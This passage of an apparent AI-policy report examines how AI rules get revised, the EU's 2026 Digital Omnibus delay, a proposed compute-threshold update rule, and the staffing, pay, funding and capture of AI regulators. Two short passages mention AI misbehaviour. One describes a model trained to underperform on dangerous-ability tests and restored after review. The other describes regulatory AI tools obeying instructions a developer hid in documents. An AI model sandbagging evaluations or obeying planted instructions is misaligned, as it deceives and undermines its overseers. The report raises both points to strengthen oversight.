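| Sunset clause (the rule expires unless renewed) | Quick to end a rule, but not to replace it | Low as the expiry date approaches | High, because legislators must vote | Opponents only have to block the renewal |
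| Automatic trigger | Fast | High if the formula and data are public | Legislators answer for the formula, but nobody decides each change | Moves to the formula and the data |
| Delegated power (officials may change part of a law) | Months | Moderate | Moderate, if legislators can object | High, with less public attention than a bill |
| Code of practice | Months | Low, because it is voluntary | Low, because legislators don't vote on it | High if companies help to write it |
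| Technical standard | Years | High once published | Low, because private bodies write it | High, because companies supply many of the experts |

The AI Act requires several reviews on a fixed schedule. Every year, the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and of high-risk uses in Annex III. It must also report on the Act's supervision system by August 2028 and on the whole Act by August 2029, and repeat both reports every four years. Most frontier models stay in use for less than four years, so the annual reviews should be more useful. However, they don't cover the duties on general-purpose models.

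Sunset clauses force legislators to reconsider a rule, but the rule expires if they can't agree. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, expired in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. If a duty to report AI incidents had a sunset clause, developers would have a reason to delay the renewal vote.

Delegated powers let the Commission change specified parts of the Act without a new law. One of them, in Article 51(3), covers the compute thresholds for models with systemic risk. Under the European Union's amended text, a change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months or revoke the power. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and then, unlike a power with a sunset clause, renews automatically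 unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the thresholds "when necessary", but doesn't set a date for checking whether they need it. California's SB 53 is better in this respect because, from January 2027, it requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the evidence every year and recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including those of a frontier model and a large developer. The legislature still has to make any changes, so acting on the recommendations is slow.

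The Code of Practice can change faster than the Act. The AI Office is supposed to encourage its revision "as appropriate", but the Act doesn't set an interval. Until July 2026, the Commission could formally approve a code for use throughout the EU, although signing it would still have been voluntary. The amending law removed that power, so the Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. If the Office added a demanding new commitment to the Code, a company could refuse to sign the new version and try to show that it complied with the Act in another way.

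The Commission can also issue guidelines on how it interprets the Act. These are quick to change and help companies plan, but they can't create new duties, and the Court of Justice can disagree with them.

Technical standards turn general duties into specific tests and procedures. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. Companies value that protection, but standards take years to write, and delays were one of the main reasons for the Act's first major revision.

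### The 2026 Omnibus

Legislators passed that revision, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, as an ordinary amending law two years before the first major evaluation was due. It didn't come from any of the Act's planned reviews.

The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but much of the preparation was late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the technical standards by April 2025, and member states had until August 2025 to appoint their authorities. The European Union cited both delays as reasons for the change. The Commission's own guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes them as still in draft when the Omnibus was published in July.

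Companies had been asking for a delay for some time. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson ruled it out the next day. In September, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued that the EU should pause the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks.

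The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published in November, proposed a delay. The Commission presented the changes as a way to encourage innovation, reduce paperwork and make Europe more competitive, according to Finance Connect's *EU agrees simplified AI rules to boost innovation and competitiveness* (2026).

Civil society groups opposed the wider package of digital reforms that included the proposal. In an open letter before the package was published, 127 organisations called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but worried that postponing the high-risk duties would weaken people's protection.

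The Commission's original proposal included an automatic trigger. The rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with latest start dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Companies would have had standards to follow, but they wouldn't have known when their duties began, and the Commission could have delayed the start by withholding its confirmation. The European Parliament replaced the trigger with fixed dates to make the timing predictable, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

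The final law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) calls this "the very last minute".

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National programmes for supervised testing of new AI systems | Ready by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
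| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies had to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | Covered by the Act's main high-risk rules | Covered by machinery law, which must include similar requirements by August 2028 |
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Systems that the AI Office supervises | No daily penalties from the Office | Daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for ignoring certain orders |

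Legislators loosened some rules and tightened others in the same law, so National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

The delay will have effects after it ends, because the high-risk rules generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules start. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. The exception is systems used by public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus therefore exempted another 16 months' worth of Annex III systems and gave providers a reason to release products before the new deadline. Many of these systems will eventually lose the exemption, since AI products often change.

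Some delay was reasonable, because providers can't easily prove that a product meets a requirement when nobody has decided how to test it, and they can't get answers from an authority that hasn't been set up. But the high-risk duties had never applied, so there was no evidence from experience that they were too strict. In that respect, the Omnibus resembles the American cases in which agencies changed a rule without learning how it worked.

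The new bans, however, responded to harm that "nudification" apps had already done. Legislators added the bans, which the Commission hadn't proposed. The process from proposal to law took just over eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. EU legislators can therefore move fairly quickly when enough of them agree.

A rule that depends on unfinished standards also rewards people who slow the standards down. Companies help to write them, and a company that dislikes the rule has little reason to hurry. This incentive exists even if nobody delayed the work deliberately. The Act already lets the Commission write its own temporary specifications when standards are late, but these weren't ready either. Legislators could have required the Commission to publish them by a set date, so that the rules could start without the standards. Without such a deadline, the same argument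 for delay may return in 2027.

### Investment and the reward for waiting

Companies often object that they can't plan if the rules keep changing. A provider that spends €5 million on a testing system may have wasted the money if a new rule requires a different one. McCray and colleagues found that some agency officials thought a rule would be harder to enforce if companies expected it to change, while others feared that revising rules would make them look weak. McCray and colleagues also suggest that companies may prefer a bad rule that stays the same to a better one that disrupts their plans.

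The history of American wind power suggests that unpredictable renewals can disrupt investment even if the policy itself hardly changes. Congress let a tax credit for wind farms expire three times between 1999 and 2003, and later renewed it each time. In the year after each expiry, companies installed over 70 per cent less new capacity than the year before. Some of them had hurried to finish projects before the credit expired, which exaggerates the fall. Safety rules may also affect investment differently from tax credits.

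Delays can also hurt the companies that prepared on time.

**Illustration 11.** Suppose that a company can prepare for a new rule now or wait. If legislators postpone the rule, waiting saves €100,000, but if they don't, a last-minute rush costs an extra €200,000. Waiting pays when

p × €100,000 > (1 − p) × €200,000,

where p is the chance of a postponement. The company should therefore wait if p is above two-thirds.

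A company that sees a 30 per cent chance that a rule will be postponed will prepare for it, but if an earlier postponement raises that estimate to 70 per cent, the company will wait. When enough companies wait, the industry is unprepared and legislators have a stronger reason to postpone the rule again.

A government can reduce this problem by using a stable procedure to change the rules. Businesses cope with interest rates that change several times a year, partly because central banks announce their meeting dates in advance and explain their decisions. An AI regulator could publish the date of each review, the evidence it will use and the minimum notice before any change takes effect. *Periodic Retrospective Review*, a recommendation by ACUS, a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, asks agencies to publish their review plans and explain what information they considered.

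Developers still have to pay for new tests when a rule changes, and knowing the date of a review doesn't tell them what the result will be. But a fixed rule is less predictable than it looks if an accident or a change of government can lead to a sudden rewrite. *Regulatory Trial and Error*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that change itself has costs, so regulators should leave a rule alone when the benefit of changing it is small.

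Companies may also change their behaviour because they know officials are collecting evidence. A developer that expects this year's test results to determine next year's rule might hold back its best model until the review is over.

### A revision rule for a compute threshold

The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk would be a good place to try a planned procedure. Article 51(3) mentions two developments that might require a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but they can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, though the figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. More efficient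 hardware pushes more models over a fixed threshold, many of them well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it.

Legislators therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. If they want to cover only the leading developers, it should rise as frontier models use more compute. If they want to cover every model that could cause a certain kind of harm, it should follow the least compute needed to produce such a model. The second aim suits severe risks better, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a competitor releases a stronger one.

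**Illustration 12.** This invented rule follows the second aim. Experts first agree on a set of secret tests for dangerous abilities and choose a reference score. Models that score above it should have the heaviest duties. The compute threshold starts at 10²⁵ operations.

| Part of the rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Data | By 31 January, developers report the compute behind every model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, including compute used to generate training data. By 31 March, outside evaluators test the strongest models of each size. |
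| Calculation | The proposed threshold is half the lowest compute of any model that reached the reference score. |
| Trigger | The proposal differs from the current threshold by a factor of 2 or more. |
| Decision-maker | The scientific panel publishes the calculation by 30 April. The Commission accepts or rejects the proposal, with written reasons. |
| Deadline | The Commission decides by 31 July, and any change applies from 1 January. |
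| Default if nobody acts | A lower threshold takes effect. A higher one does not. |
| Limit | The threshold can't change by more than a factor of 5 in a year. |

In a year of fast progress, the smallest model to reach the reference score used 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The proposed threshold is 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the current one, so the trigger applies. The Commission can't agree on a response and misses its deadline, but the lower threshold still takes effect on 1 January. The developers it newly covers have had five months to prepare.

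In a year of slow progress, small models improve less than the experts expected, and no model trained with less than 5 × 10²⁵ operations reaches the reference score. Raising the threshold to the proposed 2.5 × 10²⁵ would remove the heaviest duties from models that don't seem to need them, but if the Commission misses its deadline again, the threshold stays at 10²⁵. If ten models are between the two thresholds and the duties cost €1 million a year for each, the Commission's inaction costs their developers €10 million a year.

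The defaults are deliberately unequal because unnecessary duties cost money only until a later decision removes them, while a dangerous model that escapes the duties might cause irreversible harm. The defaults also determine who has to lobby. A developer that wants to stop a decrease must persuade the Commission to publicly reject the panel's calculation. Without a default, it would only need officials to do nothing.

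The margin in the calculation allows for models slightly more efficient than any the evaluators have tested. The factor of 2 prevents small changes from disrupting companies' plans every year. If the smallest successful model had used 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the proposed threshold would have been 8 × 10²⁴, and the existing threshold would have stayed the same.

Under the current Act, the Commission could collect the data, publish the calculation and promise to decide by a certain date, but a decrease that takes effect without a decision would probably need new legislation. Parliament and the Council might also want to keep their right to object, which would add three to six months unless the objection period ran before January.

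The test is the weakest part of the rule. A developer could train a model to do badly on questions about cyberattacks and restore the skill after the review. Evaluators would need to fine-tune some models to look for hidden abilities, and the panel would need to replace leaked questions. If the new questions were accidentally harder, fewer models would reach the reference score and the proposed threshold would rise, even though the models were just as dangerous. The evaluators should therefore give the old and new tests to the same models before the panel changes the reference score.

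## Staffing, funding and protecting the regulator

A regulator needs skilled officials to revise a compute threshold every year, and many of them would also have to read incident reports, repeat auditors' tests and draft orders. How much of this work the regulator can do depends on its staff, pay, computing, access, legal powers and independence. Too little of any one of these tends to stop a particular task first.

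| Shortage | What fails first |
|---|---|
| People | Follow-up questions after a report arrives |
| Pay | Technical testing, because specialists get the best outside offers |
| Computing | Evaluations of the most capable models |
| Access | Checks on what developers claim, especially about internal use |
| Legal powers | Corrections that a developer doesn't want to make |
| Independence | Findings that would embarrass a large developer or a government |

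An understaffed regulator can still send letters and collect reports, so it may look busy. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech business site, tells companies to expect selective enforcement that starts with complaints. Such enforcement would miss many problems inside developers, because those problems rarely give outsiders anything to complain about.

A computing shortage is harder to notice because the tests still produce results. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that models succeed at more cyberattack tasks when evaluators spend more on each evaluation. A regulator that can run only short tests will therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the same model. The institute has priority access to national supercomputers, but the AI Act doesn't specify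 where the AI Office should get its computing. Renting it from a commercial cloud company could be a security problem, and some of those companies also develop frontier models.

### How many people the EU has

The AI Office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament, as reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Other counts of the unit are slightly lower. Stan (2026) gives 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and tportal gives 37 in *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 "additional" people, but the other counts suggest that this was the size of the existing unit.

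The Office had a slow start. According to Euronews (2024), the Commission planned for about 100 staff but expected no extra money from the EU's 2021–2027 budget. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, tportal reports. The Commission then appointed a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked mainly on telecoms and technology funding.

Its Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict, but they are outside advisers and can't replace staff who follow one developer every week.

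National authorities are harder to assess, and member states appointed many of them late. Gardhouse and colleagues found that governments were still deciding how large these bodies should be, and that a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives governments until December 2027 to hire people to enforce them.

### Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute had over 150 staff around the end of 2024, according to an opinion piece by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the institute started with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, and that at least two of the Office's staff moved there in 2025. The institute tests models that developers agree to share, but it is not a regulator and can't order developers to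 correct anything.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on voluntary access. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose overall staff figures are a poor guide to the centre's size. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, which would pay for a few dozen specialists at most.

New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). DIGIT is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, so it can borrow the department's lawyers and cybersecurity staff. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help review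 developers' safety frameworks (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*). In November the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*).

California's SB 53 splits the work among three bodies that all have other responsibilities, instead of creating a comparable office. The state could therefore receive a worrying report without employing anyone whose main job is to understand it.

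The table compares these bodies with two established American regulators, using rounded figures for 2024.

| Body | Staff | What it oversees | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, with over 40 on AI safety | General-purpose models and some AI systems | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 150 around the end of 2024 | Tests models that developers share | No |
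| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No separate official figure | Tests models that developers share | No |
| New York's DIGIT | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Frontier developers | Yes, from January 2027 |
| California | No dedicated office | Frontier developers | Yes, through the attorney general |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | 94 power reactors, plus other nuclear sites and materials | Yes |
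| US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | About 3,500 | About 1,000 banks | Yes |

The nuclear regulator has roughly 30 employees for each reactor, although many of them work on waste, medical materials or new designs. If the AI safety unit concentrated on ten developers, it would have four people for each. Reactors require a lot of physical inspection, so AI may not need 30 people per developer. But governments have often decided that a dangerous industry justifies a large regulator.

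### How many people would be enough?

**Illustration 13.** Suppose that a regulator oversees ten developers and assigns five people to each, which takes 50 people. It also reviews 40 models a year at 12 person-weeks each, and investigates 200 incidents a year at two person-weeks each. The reviews and investigations take 480 + 400 = 880 person-weeks, or another 20 people if each works 44 weeks a year, for a total of 70. The regulator would also need lawyers, managers and support staff.

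| Change to one assumption | Total staff |
|---|---|
| No change | 70 |
| Ten people per developer | 120 |
| Twenty developers, with the same number of reviews and incidents | 120 |
| Twice as many model reviews, or twice as long for each | 81 |
| Twice as many incidents, or twice as long for each | 79 |
| 40 working weeks a year | 72 |

Team size and the number of developers affect the total most, because the teams account for 50 of the 70 people. With teams of 15 to 20, like those the Federal Reserve assigned to the largest banks, the regulator would need 170 to 220 people.

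The estimate for incidents is less certain than the one for developers and could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two. If a broad reporting rule produced 2,000 incidents and officials spent two person-weeks investigating each, the total would rise to about 152 staff. The regulator would have to sort the reports quickly and investigate only the important ones.

The estimate also assumes that every post is filled by someone who already knows the job. If a quarter of the 70 leave each year, and each replacement takes six months to become useful, the regulator has to hire 17 or 18 people a year and loses the work of about nine full-time employees while they learn.

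Several groups have asked for more staff than the AI Office has now. The experts who led drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the whole Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. AI Founders reports that eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a researcher's estimate that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. Most of these numbers come from people who want strict enforcement, but even the estimate of 70 is well above the unit's present size.

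### Pay

Recruiting those people may be harder than finding the money for them. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical staff. The AI Office pays $52,000 to $109,000 and the UK institute $126,000 to $175,000. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, offers $200,000 to $340,000. Leading AI companies typically pay $241,000 to $422,000 in their European offices, excluding shares. The gap in take-home pay is slightly smaller than the gap in base salaries, because EU officials pay an EU tax instead of national income tax and often receive allowances.

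Regulators don't need to match the companies' salaries, because some specialists will accept less money for work they consider important. The UK institute has recruited well while paying far less than the companies do. But the AI Office's highest salary is below the institute's lowest, and its recruitment is also slow. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the slowness partly to administrative requirements and pressure to balance nationalities.

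Legislators can exempt specialists from ordinary pay scales. The US Congress has let bank regulators set their own pay since 1989, partly to help them compete with banks for staff. At €200,000 per person, including office costs, the 70 people in the estimate would cost €14 million a year. Doubling that to attract better candidates would still cost less than one large fine under the AI Act. The main obstacles to higher pay are resentment among other officials and the need to change employment rules.

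### Public budgets or industry fees

A regulator funded from the public budget has to justify its spending to elected politicians, who can cut its funding. It competes with more popular causes, and new posts attract criticism whatever their purpose. The European Conservative's *European Commission wants to expand Brussels bureaucracy by another 2,500 staff* reports that a taxpayers' association objects to the posts the Commission wants for 2028 to 2034, which are partly for work on cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. An EU budget lasts seven years, so a plan made before an AI breakthrough can limit hiring long afterwards.

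Fees make companies pay for the oversight work they create, and fee revenue can rise with the number of developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget this way, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency recovers almost all of its budget. New York has also chosen fees to fund its new office, which the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes as pro rata assessments on large frontier developers.

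Under the Digital Services Act, the EU already charges the largest online platforms for their own supervision, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual net income. That formula would work badly for AI, because a company without profits can owe nothing, and several leading developers have lost money while growing fast. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok on procedural grounds, because the Commission had set the method for calculating them in the wrong kind of legal act.

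For AI, each developer could pay according to its spending on training and research. Dividing the €14 million equally among ten developers would be simpler, but €1.4 million matters much more to a company with €100 million in revenue than to one with €20 billion.

Fees can also make a regulator reluctant to lose a company that pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could sometimes switch regulators by changing their type of licence. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007, moving to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had supplied more than a tenth of that agency's revenue. Congress abolished the agency after the crisis. An AI law should therefore set the fee itself and give developers no choice of regulator. A reserve fund would let the regulator keep working if a large developer left the market or refused to pay.

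### How capture happens

Regulatory capture, a regulator's tendency to serve the firms it oversees, can happen without bribery. An official may hope for a job at a developer and avoid making enemies there. She may also depend on its engineers to explain its systems, or come to like and admire the people she meets every week.

Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes regulators more lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively. Employers may prefer officials who have shown skill to those who have done favours. AI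 supervisors could resemble either group, depending on whether developers hire them for their expertise or for their favours.

Dependence on the companies for information is harder to avoid, because few people outside them understand frontier models. 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна* reports that the AI Office engaged specialists from METR to help with oversight. OpenAI had also brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. METR's knowledge of the case could be useful, and its role there doesn't show that it was biased. But the Commission should publish how it applied its independence test to an organisation that works with both the regulator and a company under its oversight.

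Regulators can come to sympathize with the firms they oversee even without a financial interest. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what its supervisors had missed before the financial crisis. He found that the supervisors deferred too much to banks and were afraid to disagree with their superiors.

Governments can put pressure on regulators too. The AI Office enforces the Act but also promotes European AI, and the Commission it belongs to handles trade disputes with Washington. The US Atomic Energy Commission likewise both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought promotion was weakening safety. Separating the AI Office's enforcement staff from its industrial policy staff would be a smaller version of that split.

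### Remedies and their costs

Rotation stops supervisors from spending too long with one company, and Wills suggests moving them at least every five years. Five years is a long time in AI, but annual moves would waste much of what supervisors learn. Moving one member of a five-person team every six months would give each person about two and a half years with a company and leave four colleagues who know it at each change.

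A cooling-off period temporarily bars former officials from joining companies they oversaw. Senior American bank examiners generally have to wait a year. A longer or wider ban would make recruitment harder, since a young engineer may not join a regulator if she would be barred from the whole industry for three years after leaving. The regulator could limit the ban to developers the official supervised and pay part of her salary while it lasts.

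Publishing findings once the developer has fixed the problem also helps against capture, because outsiders can compare what officials found with what happened later.

A second reviewer from another team could check every decision to close a serious case or lift a restriction. The reviewer should see the underlying evidence as well as the supervisor's summary, and should record any disagreement before discussing it with the team. Beim's findings suggest that staff otherwise keep quiet when they disagree with their superiors. If the regulator makes 40 such decisions a year and each check takes a week, the checks would require less than one full-time post.

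### The case against an understaffed regulator

Sceptics argue that a state without enough experts may do more harm than good. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention distributed faulty coronavirus tests. FDA rules made it difficult for other laboratories to offer their own until the agency relaxed them on 29 February. An AI authority could make a similar mistake by requiring a test that doesn't work, or by delaying a safety update that its staff don't understand.

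A weak regulator can also give false assurance. Customers may assume that officials have checked a model when they have not, and the developer may relax its own checks.

**Illustration 14.** Suppose a developer's own checks catch 80 per cent of serious defects, so 20 per cent get through. After a regulator arrives, the developer cuts its spending on checks until they catch only 70 per cent. If the regulator catches 20 per cent of the defects the developer misses, 24 per cent of all serious defects get through (0.3 × 0.8), more than before. The regulator has to catch more than a third of what the developer misses to bring the share below the original 20 per cent.

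Europe's experience gives sceptics some support. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act. The newsletter also reports Voss's criticism that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes. But Voss wants stronger enforcement, and had earlier called for more than 200 staff. Slow hiring is a reason to change how the Commission recruits, as well as to doubt what it can do.

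Waiting to regulate until the state is competent is also risky. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) discusses what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench weak measures, but waiting for better evidence can leave people exposed to harm. Waiting also makes staffing harder, because a regulator with nothing to do will struggle to attract or train experts.

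A small regulator can start with a few firms, because covering five developers properly would be better than sending questionnaires to fifty. If it assigns three people to each of five developers and also handles 20 model reviews and 100 incidents, the method in Illustration 13 gives a total of 25 staff. The AI safety unit already has more people than that, although it also has to write guidance and revise a Code.

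Officials can also build skill by testing models themselves. The UK institute took under three months to hire people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces*. This suggests that governments can recruit such people, but it doesn't show that the institute could run a regulator, since supervisors also need to interview managers, write orders and defend them in court.

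AI tools could help officials compare safety frameworks, search logs or group similar incidents. They would reduce staffing only modestly if the teams assigned to each developer still make up the largest share of staff. In Illustration 13, halving the time spent on both reviews and incidents would cut the staff needed from 70 to 60. The tools could also miss an unusual report, leak confidential information or follow instructions a developer had hidden in a document. A regulator should run them on its own computers, avoid using a developer's model to assess that developer, and have staff read a random sample of what the tools dismissed.

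The Commission may be slow to adopt such tools. In October, outside advisers recommended that it appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and run trials in two or three volunteer departments by the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). Some caution is sensible for confidential files, but staff could start using the tools on published safety frameworks immediately.

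None of these measures removes the risk of false assurance while a regulator is small. The regulator could reduce that risk by publishing, for each model, which of the developer's claims its staff have tested, which they have only read and which they have not examined. Customers and insurers would then know which claims they still needed to check themselves.
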